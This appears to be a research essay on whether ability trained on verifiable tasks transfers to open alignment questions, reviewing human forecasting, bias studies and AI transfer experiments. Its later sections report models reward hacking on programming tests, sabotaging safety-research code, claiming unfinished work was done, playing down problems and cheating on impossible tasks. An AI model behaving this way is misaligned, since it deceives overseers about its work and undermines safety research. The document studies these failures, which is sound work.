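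Differences in accuracy between forecasters in the tournament were surprisingly consistent from one period to the next, so success was not just luck. The more accurate forecasters tended to have higher scores for abstract reasoning, numeracy, open-mindedness and political knowledge. These correlations were modest, about 0.2 for the reasoning test and about 0.1 for numeracy and open-mindedness. Participants who scored two standard deviations above the mean in reasoning would therefore be, on average, less than half a standard deviation above the mean in accuracy. The correlation is probably higher in the general population, because almost all the participants were well educated.

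People's habits during the tournament were a better predictor. How often they updated their forecasts correlated at about 0.5 with accuracy. Forecasters randomly assigned to a short training in probability, or to a team that shared information and argued about it, also did better.

This is the strongest evidence from people that good judgment carries over from one subject to another. The questions covered many countries and subjects, and hardly anyone could have been a specialist in more than a few of them. No formula gave the answers, so forecasters had to weigh conflicting evidence, as alignment researchers do. They took the tests before the events happened, so success at forecasting can't have caused the high test scores.

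But these questions were all resolved, usually within months. The organisers had to choose events precise enough to score, whereas many long-range forecasts, as Open Philanthropy notes, are too vague to judge or depend on information that nobody can get. Forecasters could learn from their results, and they could follow the news and revise their estimates while a question was open. Frequent updating, the habit that best predicted accuracy, helps only if new information keeps arriving and points in the right direction. Mellers and colleagues therefore show that general ability improves judgment on questions outside people's specialities that events later settle. Expecting the same benefit on alignment questions that may never be settled is an extrapolation from that result.

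Proven forecasters and specialists can judge such questions very differently. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, estimated threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The two groups spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share the best ones, but neither changed the other's views much.

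Even in 2100, it may not be clear who was right. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.6% chance and the other group 97%, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03.

The superforecasters' record may also be less relevant to AI than it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later compared some of the shorter-term forecasts with what happened. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. Both forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters were further off despite their better general record. One milestone isn't enough to tell who has better judgment about AI risk, but it is a reason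 not to prefer the superforecasters automatically.

### Does cleverness protect against bias?

A forecaster who is wrong about an election soon finds out. On an open question, people can keep defending a mistaken view for decades, and a clever person may be better at defending it. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), by the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, reviews research on myside bias, the tendency to produce and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

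In one experiment by Stanovich and West, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Among students who read the same figures about an American car, only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher SAT scores were about as biased as the rest. Stanovich, West and Toplak found that intelligence had very little relation to myside bias across many kinds of test. More intelligent people do better when told to set their opinions aside, so they seem able to reason more fairly but often don't do it unprompted.

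Even if ability leaves the bias unchanged, it can make people more certain. In the 1980s the psychologist David Perkins asked people to list arguments on public issues. Those with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side, but hardly any more for the other side. Suppose the evidence on an issue is balanced, and each argument multiplies a person's odds on the side it supports by 1.5. Someone who starts at even odds and finds three arguments for one side and one against it ends up about 69% confident. An abler person who finds six for and one against ends up about 88% confident. Both looked too little for objections, but the abler person ends up further from the even odds that the evidence supports.

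Dan Kahan and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a study of 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw the results of an imaginary skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, though the cream may look effective because 223 is the largest number. Most participants misread the results, and more numerate people did better.

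Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime in place of rashes. With this version, numerate people did much better than less numerate people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it agreed with their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate people, the difference was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, checking the figures when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

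This result has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) gave little support to the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. The original experiment is also hard to interpret, because somebody with good grounds for believing that gun bans reduce crime should be more suspicious of a table that suggests otherwise, so checking it more carefully isn't necessarily biased. There is therefore only weak evidence that cleverness makes people more biased, and much better evidence that clever people are about as biased as everyone else.

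Philosophers are a useful test because they are trained to reason about questions that no experiment can settle. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics to judge pairs of moral cases. In one pair, the choice is whether to save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, or by pushing one person in front of it. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the two cases more alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

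In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on that issue or had held a stable opinion on it beforehand.

Philosophers do reason better than other people in some ways. In a 2010 study by Jonathan Livengood and colleagues, people with philosophical training did better than others of similar education on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5, as anyone can check by adding up the prices. If a philosopher's view of the trolley cases depends on which one she saw first, she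 has no similar way to find out.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman could detect a fault in judgment without knowing the right answers, because the order of two questions shouldn't determine a considered opinion. Their method has limits, since many philosophers would have given the same answers in either order, and a stable opinion can still be wrong. Philosophers also usually develop their views over years of argument with colleagues. But these were familiar cases in the philosophers' own subject, so if training had made their judgments much more stable, the difference should have appeared there.

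### Two ways to read the evidence

An optimist can argue that able people reason better everywhere, and that the benefit is just harder to see when nobody can score the answers. The tournament results make this plausible. Someone who notices a small sample or an overlooked explanation when making a forecast about Syria would still notice it if the organisers cancelled the question and never scored the forecast.

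A pessimist can say that feedback corrects able people, and that without it they use their ability to defend what they already believe. The record of the hedgehogs supports this view, since many were distinguished and remained confident through repeated failures, and so does the finding that intelligence doesn't reduce myside bias. But the strongest version, that ability makes judgment worse, depends largely on a result from Kahan and colleagues that others have mostly failed to reproduce.

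The evidence best supports the view that ability helps less on open questions than on questions that resolve. Ability helps people understand the evidence and avoid plain errors of reasoning, but does little to make them look for objections to their own views. This weakness matters less when events correct people, because a one-sided forecaster loses points and can change. Starting beliefs matter more without that correction. Two equally brilliant people who begin on opposite sides of an alignment dispute may both improve their arguments for ten years and end up no closer to agreement, even though at least one of them is wrong.

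## Does skill trained on checkable tasks spread in AI systems?

Researchers can test whether skill transfers in an AI model by training copies of it on different tasks and comparing the results. This tests transfer more directly than most studies of people do, because the copies start out identical. Nobody can run the same comparison on a mathematician to find out how her judgment would have developed if she had spent twenty years on something else. The main weakness is that most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that have done well in research mathematics.

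### Rewards for correct answers and for preferred ones

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not at answering requests, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people or another model have written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

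In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, an automatic check decides the reward. Let x be a problem, a(x) its known answer and y the model's response. Then

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y equals a(x), and 0 otherwise.

In a common version of the method, the model writes several responses to each problem, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The adjusted reward of response i is

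Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. A response that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning gets the same score as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

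Advice and conversation have no known answer to compare with. For these, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, collect many such choices, and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each response a score s(x, y), and developers usually fit the scores so that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))).

A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of being preferred. In the final step, developers train the language model to maximise

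average of s(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before the training, and KL measures how far their output probabilities have drifted apart. Developers choose β to set how heavily to penalise this drift. They penalise it because a reward model may give misleading scores to responses unlike those that people compared.

### Mathematics practice and better conversation

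Developers usually use a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for chat, so comparing the two kinds of training normally changes both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. Each copy's prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering) or ordinary chat requests.

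The table shows scores in per cent. MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test conversation, and their scores reflect how often an AI judge prefers the tested model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
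| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

An optimist can point to the copy that practised only mathematics with a verifier, which also improved greatly at conversation and gained 24 points in programming, although its training problems included almost no programming. Better formatting doesn't explain its progress in mathematics, because the share of MATH500 problems it reasoned about incorrectly fell from 26.6% to 19.6%.

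A pessimist can point out that the copy trained on chat did far better at conversation than the copy trained on mathematics, which gained about 45% as much on AlpacaEval and about 71% as much on Arena-Hard. More training on checkable tasks doesn't seem to close the gap. An earlier model of the same size, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 35.6 after training on mathematics and 63.6 after training on chat.

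The chat-trained copy also nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH500, though its reward model was never given a known answer. It fell slightly behind only on harder competition problems, solving 11.7% compared with the other copy's 14.3%. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gains in mathematics and programming.

A thousand chat requests can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out ability that the model already had from pretraining. *Reasoning Curriculum* (Pang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies in which models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Yin and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a small amount of reinforcement learning helps in many fields, but weaker evidence that skills a model acquires through very long training in mathematics would help it elsewhere.

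### Where the gains stopped

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer. The study compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks that covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes questions about law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task their training had covered and lost 3.2 points on the others.

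Individual models varied widely around these averages. Twelve of the 18 lost accuracy outside their field, three of them by more than 20 points, while one of the others gained 24. Eight did worse even on the kinds of task they had trained on. Something probably went wrong in the training of those eight, so they are poor evidence about whether skill spreads.

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from one field. Training in mathematics helped with programming too, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over only between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning.

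But the third copy, which was trained on knowledge-intensive questions, also got worse on benchmarks of that kind, while it improved at mathematics. A model this small may lack the necessary facts about law and medicine, and training in reasoning can't supply them. Because even direct training on such questions failed, the experiment can't show much about whether skill spreads to them from other tasks.

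Unlike Yin and colleagues' base model, the model had also already learned to reason, by imitating the output of a much larger one. When Hu and colleagues gave the mathematics training to a different model, its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. One of their findings is more worrying for systems with very long training. As the mathematics training went on, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened before it levelled off.

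### Learning by imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Some had also improved at other tasks and others had got worse, and the training method predicted which better than size or design did. Huan and colleagues then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, and another learned through reinforcement learning, using only the correct answers.

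On a hard mathematics competition, the base model scored 13%, the imitating copy 52% and the reinforced copy 56%. In programming, the imitating copy fell from 30% to 22%, while the reinforced copy rose to 41%. On a test of following instructions, the imitating copy fell from 69% to 42%, and the reinforced copy stayed at 70%. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores could not have told which copy had become worse at programming and following instructions.

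The likely reason is that imitation trains a model towards text it would not have written itself, which changes much besides its mathematics. Reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own responses more likely than others. Consistent with this, the reinforced copy's output probabilities changed less than the imitating copy's. The reinforced copy mostly changed its use of logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas the imitating copy also changed its use of many words unrelated to the problems.

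Huan and colleagues measure transfer as the average relative gain on other tasks, expressed as a percentage of the average relative gain in mathematics. The reinforced copy scored about 80 on this index for other reasoning tasks, but would have scored about 15 without one planning test. Its accuracy on that test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. The imitating copy improved just as much on the test, so the base model had probably failed it for some simple reason, such as giving its answers in the wrong form.

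Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, used imitation on a much larger scale, training models on millions of worked solutions in either mathematics or programming. The models trained on mathematics then did badly at programming, and vice versa, even when they had been extensively pretrained.

More surprisingly, some of Hassid and colleagues' models did well without any pretraining. A 14-billion-parameter model that started from random parameters and was trained only on worked programming solutions solved 51% of the problems in a competitive programming test, compared with 60% for a pretrained model given the same training. A model trained on nothing about medicine, history or AI can therefore look like a good reasoner if the test covers only programming. Leading systems, however, have broad pretraining and further training in many fields, a combination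 the study didn't test. It also didn't use reinforcement learning.

### Why the results conflict

The findings differ partly because the training methods differ, and imitation does more damage than reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues also found that a copy trained to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions was about as good at conversation as the base model, while one trained to imitate 5,000 conversations got much worse at it, falling from 26.5 to 12.6 on Arena-Hard. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports the same contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning for a small model that learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims. The model improved on other mathematics tests with reinforcement learning but not with the imitation that preceded it, though those tests were similar to its training tasks.

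Whether skill spreads also depends on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Google's Gemma 3 after reinforcement learning on identical mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. An experiment on one model can therefore give the opposite result on another, and several of the best-known experiments rely mainly on Qwen models.

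Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures transfer between mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning. Training in one field and testing in another showed an improvement over the base model in nine of the twelve possible pairings. Training on mathematics transferred best, but training in the other fields did little for performance in mathematics or harmed it. A study that trains models on mathematics will therefore tend to find more transfer than one that trains them on database queries.

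How a model practises may matter more than the subject. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares different ways of using mathematics textbooks to train models to write proofs. Models trained through what the paper calls self-learning also improved on some tasks outside mathematics, including a 4.5-point gain in reasoning with specialist knowledge. Models given passages by a fixed procedure did worse than the untrained model at searching for information. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of shared elements, because a model that has learned to find what it needs in a textbook can use the same skill elsewhere.

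Practice can also help in ways that a test straight afterwards doesn't show. Pang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model briefly by imitation, then by reinforcement learning in mathematics alone, and finally by reinforcement learning in six fields together. The mathematics stage raised scores in science and in reading tables, lowered them in programming, and left them near zero on logic puzzles. Yet after the final stage, the model was better at logic puzzles than one that had skipped the mathematics stage. Part of this advantage may come from the additional training. But if mathematics prepares a model to learn other things, the benefit appeared only once the model could practise those things with automatic checks, which open alignment questions don't have.

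Skills might spread further in larger models, but the available evidence doesn't show it. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, larger versions of a model gained more inside their field than outside it. Pang and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics solved 90% of the problems in MATH500 but only about 1% of a set of logic puzzles. A model of the same size with more varied training solved 45% of the puzzles. No controlled comparison on a leading commercial system appears to be public. These systems are many times larger and have much more varied training, so the small experiments could underestimate how far their skills spread.

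Differences in difficulty can also limit how far skill spreads. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems of one difficulty level and tested them on the others. Training on hard problems helped with easy ones, but the reverse effect was much weaker. The models' average scores were almost identical and so hid this difference. Researchers who hope that a system's skill will extend from solved problems to open ones are usually relying on the weaker effect, from easier problems to harder ones.

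Chen and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's practice questions and another on its test questions. Both scored 74.0% on the test. Training on the test questions brought no advantage, apparently because the practice questions were so similar to them. A high score on unseen questions may therefore be genuine but still be evidence of only a narrow skill.

Two systems with the same mathematics score may differ greatly in their other abilities, depending on how their developers trained them. Developers usually don't disclose this information, so it is hard for outsiders to infer a system's other abilities from its score.

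### One dimension behind many scores

Researchers can compare finished models rather than train new ones, and check whether those that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, does this with principal component analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with the columns usually rescaled to have the same spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is the first component, and the share of the total variance it captures shows how well a single number can replace all the scores.

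If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, that share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and five benchmarks with correlations of 0.875 would give 90%.

Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half the variance in its collection of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks. He gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for people, which two of these three figures exceed. Benchmarks in different categories also correlate almost as strongly as those in the same category. Epoch AI reports median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79, respectively.

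General progress over time inflates these figures, as it does any correlation across generations of models. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same month, and scores on each vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that general progress over several years adds the same variation to both scores, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Across all the models, the two scores will then have a correlation of 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks covering long periods will show higher correlations for this reason.

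Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component, and benchmark scores look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

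The second component was high for models that did well at working independently on a computer but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was concentrating on programming agents at the time. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because excellence in programming had not made Claude exceptional at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data.

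The second component differs in other analyses. In Krakauer's five benchmarks, it separates elementary arithmetic problems and programming from harder mathematics and science, and it accounts for only about 7% of the variance. Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% when models that reason at length before answering appeared in late 2024. But the 64% figure comes from four models and four benchmarks, and with so few models, the first component would often account for more than half of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm the change statistically.

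In a deep world, a strong record in mathematics would be good evidence of ability on open alignment questions. In a contingent world, an ability improves when developers can measure it and pay to improve it. They can do that for theorem proving, but hardly for judging whether there is enough evidence that a new system is safe. Such judgment could then fall behind without any benchmark showing it, even while scores improved on all of them.

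### Uneven abilities

Some gaps in AI systems' abilities are hard to reconcile with a purely deep world. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 90% of MATH500 but almost none of the logic puzzles, whereas a person with that mathematics score could probably solve many of them. The form of the model's answers may explain some of its failures, but a smaller model that had practised on logic puzzles solved 44% of the same set.

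Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval and scores on a difficult test of general knowledge, though few models had taken both. The other correlations in his data were much higher, so this one may be due to chance.

Developers can fill a known gap by collecting suitable problems and training on them, and Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this approach. But if a developer has trained a system separately on twenty fields, success in all twenty is weaker evidence about a twenty-first than the same success by a person who had studied only two of them. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the first component. Outsiders, though, don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

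### Preferred answers and sound answers

None of these experiments tested whether a model's judgment is sound on questions that nobody can check. The law and medicine questions in Hu and colleagues' benchmarks have answer keys, so they are checkable tasks on less familiar subjects. Yin and colleagues scored conversation, which has no answer key, but their scores measure a judge model's preferences.

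Those scores depend heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained copy's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained copy's from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained copy still scored higher, and it also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. But the reward model was trained on human preferences, and the judges' scores probably reflect many of the same preferences, so the chat-trained copy's training was close to the test. This may explain part of the gap between the two copies, so the gap doesn't show that mathematics training did less for the soundness of the model's advice.

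Preferred answers are often also sound, because people can recognise many mistakes. How much soundness improves with the score depends on what else people respond to. Let the score of an answer be S + P, where S is its soundness and P is everything else that makes people like it, such as fluency or agreement with their own views. If S and P vary independently along bell curves, then choosing answers with higher scores raises S by this share of the increase in the score:

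variance of S / (variance of S + variance of P).

If P and S vary equally, half of the improvement is in soundness. If P's standard deviation is three times that of S, only a tenth is.

Researchers are trying to make such scores more precise. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that models can learn to exploit reward models, and that judges with a fixed list of criteria are often imprecise and can be exploited too. Their method compares pairs of answers and changes the criteria during training. It improved a model's results on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, by 14.6%. Doctors wrote the criteria for that test, and doctors can learn from trials and patient records when they are wrong.

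Motwani and colleagues rely on the idea that recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one, as does Leike when he argues that people can check alignment research. This is often true, but not for the questions that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. If reviewers of those questions share a mistaken theory, training a system on their verdicts would make its answers more convincing and less accurate, and the reviewers would record the change as progress.

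## Does a capable AI apply its ability where nobody can check?

A system that endorses its reviewers' mistake may lack the skill to notice it. It may also have the skill but not look for the mistake, or notice it and leave it out of its report. In the last two cases, the system doesn't apply its ability to the question, so the fourth condition fails. More training can supply a missing skill, but it won't by itself make a system try harder or report honestly. A more skilled system may write a more convincing report about work it hasn't done.

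Human cases seldom let us tell these explanations apart. When a drug company's researchers reach a favourable conclusion about its product, nobody can rerun the study with the same researchers but no sponsor. With an AI system, researchers can restart from the same point, change one sentence of the instructions and see whether the answer improves. If it does, the system probably had the ability from the start.

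### Does competence spread further than good aims?

Some alignment researchers expect competence to carry over to new situations more reliably than good aims do. They start by noting that training never rewards exactly what developers intend. Some answer keys contain errors, some test programs have bugs, and models find ways to score well that nobody considered.

According to the argument, these flaws do little harm to ability because being clever helps with almost any task. If a bug makes a training game harder than intended, a model that learns to work around it still gets practice in solving problems. The flaws can distort a model's aims much more easily, because only a narrow range of aims would match what the developers want. If the people who rate answers slightly prefer agreement to candour, a model that flatters them a little will score better than one that cares only about the truth,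 so training selects against the aim the developers wanted.

After training, the argument goes, a model with a bad habit in arithmetic will sooner or later write a program that produces absurd results. The faulty program gets in the way of whatever the model is trying to achieve, so the model has a reason to find the mistake. But if it has learned to care too much about approval, no program will crash as a result, and it can judge that aim only by the aims it already has. People are in a similar position, since natural selection gave them sexual desire because desire led to children, but learning this doesn't make anyone feel obliged to give up contraception.

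Developers regularly discover such flaws, so the starting point is hard to dispute. The claim that almost any training improves ability needs more qualification. Huan and colleagues found that learning mathematics by imitation can make a model worse at other tasks. Reinforcement learning fits the argument better, since it can improve a model's mathematics even when the rewards are random.

The argument that reality corrects errors of ability holds only where feedback arrives in time. If a system wrongly concludes that a safety test will still work on a more capable model, no immediate failure reveals the mistake. The system can look for contradictions in its reasoning or test related predictions, but the forecasters Tetlock called hedgehogs could do that too, and many of them stayed confidently wrong for years. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect competence on checkable tasks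 and much less reason to expect it on open alignment questions, where errors of judgment, like errors of aim, get no reliable correction from outside the system.

Trainers are not the only ones who can correct errors in an AI's aims. Customers complain about assistants that deceive them and may leave for a competitor, but only if they notice the deception. A system might also correct its own aims if it had learned to want whatever aims its developers intended, because it would treat any difference as a mistake to fix, but somebody would first have to instil that wish.

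There is also evidence that aims learned on some tasks can carry over to very different ones, though these aims are not necessarily good. In an experiment described in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious requests. When the researchers had it work on code for safety research, it tried to undermine the work in about 12% of trials. After standard safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in longer independent tasks.

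When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules in general only when it goes against the model's instructions. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that were vulnerable to cheating, so the 12% isn't an estimate for commercial systems. But the experiment shows that learning to cheat on checkable tasks can affect how a model behaves on alignment research. Honesty might spread in the same way if developers consistently rewarded it.

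### Mistakes that survive review

An AI system can produce misleading research without having bad aims. Bowkis and colleagues argue that, even without deliberate sabotage, training on human approval would leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose an AI agent's reports contain 1,000 errors. Half are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 10%. Then suppose training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 50 easy and 450 subtle errors. Reviewers used to catch 500 errors and now catch 90, so they will probably conclude that the reports are more than five times as reliable. But the number of errors they miss has only fallen from 500 to 410. If the agent writes ten times as many reports, reviewers will miss 4,100 errors.

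In this example training reduces the number of hidden errors, but it can also increase them if reviewers prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission that the evidence is unclear. Human researchers also want to please referees and funders, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that the pressure is stronger on AI systems, because training adjusts them directly towards whatever people approve of.

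They expect AI systems to make unfamiliar mistakes as well. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not look for it. This mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it. Mistakes in an alignment method for a superhuman system might be harder to notice and correct, since the method could depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

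AI systems are also more likely than people to share mistakes, for instance when they inherit the biases of the same reward model. Checking pairs of studies for common assumptions won't find every such connection. Suppose either exactly one of three studies is wrong or all three are, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. Each study is then wrong half the time, and any two look independent. If all three were independent, they would all be right one time in eight, but here they are never all right.

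Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select a few key papers so that people have less evidence to combine. But people would have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter. A similar problem arises when agents invent their own measures of alignment, since a flaw in a measure affects all later research that tries to improve the score.

Because of the effect of human approval, some alignment researchers expect the same AI systems to make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields and produce poor but convincing work on alignment. The record so far is consistent with this, since AI has achieved most in mathematics and programming, where checking is easiest. But AI might also do poor work on alignment because the problem is unusually difficult for everyone. If the cause is that alignment work is hard to check, the same systems should also do poor work in other fields where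 people can't easily judge the answers, even fields that human experts don't find especially difficult.

### Work that looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for difficult research and programming, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily grade. The models seemed to barely try on conceptual or writing tasks, where automatic grading doesn't help.

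Some of his examples separate skill from effort and honesty quite well. He asked a model to write a set of questions that each took several steps to answer, but its questions gave away the result of one step. When he asked to see some, the model showed him a tidy sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw. In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers, and the script reported errors. The model told him the task was done, though it could describe the failure when he asked about it later.

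In both cases, a simple question was enough to get the right answer, so a lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't show that the model had decided to deceive him. Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent. He suspects they have a set of habits that make their work look successful, probably because training rewarded apparent success on tasks that were hard to grade. He adds that techniques such as telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable haven't removed the problem in practice.

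Greenblatt found that having a second AI model review the work helped. But reviewers sometimes accepted the first model's flattering account of its work, and they were more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them to look for it. Their assessments could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating looked better despite achieving less. By combining reviews with instructions written for the particular problem, he solved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of another. This required people to work out what was going wrong, which would be harder if they couldn't judge the work themselves.

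This is one experienced researcher's account, not a controlled study. Greenblatt chose unusually hard tasks and often left the models to work alone for a long time, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to have less trouble. On some kinds of task he saw cheating well over half the time, but he doesn't know how far that rate applies to other tasks. Anthropic has since released newer models than the ones he used.

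In April 2026 he predicted a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist where experts often disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice than failures in conceptual alignment research, which few customers buy and few people can judge.

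### Tasks that nobody can complete

Developers can separate honesty from skill in a more controlled way by giving a model an impossible programming task. The right response is to say that the task can't be done. A model that passes the tests anyway must have cheated, and a lack of skill can't explain a claim to have finished.

Bowkis and colleagues report two results on impossible tasks from the developers' documents. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the tasks in 29% of samples. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even with clear instructions not to. These figures come from different models and conditions, so they don't show which model is most honest or how much the instructions helped.

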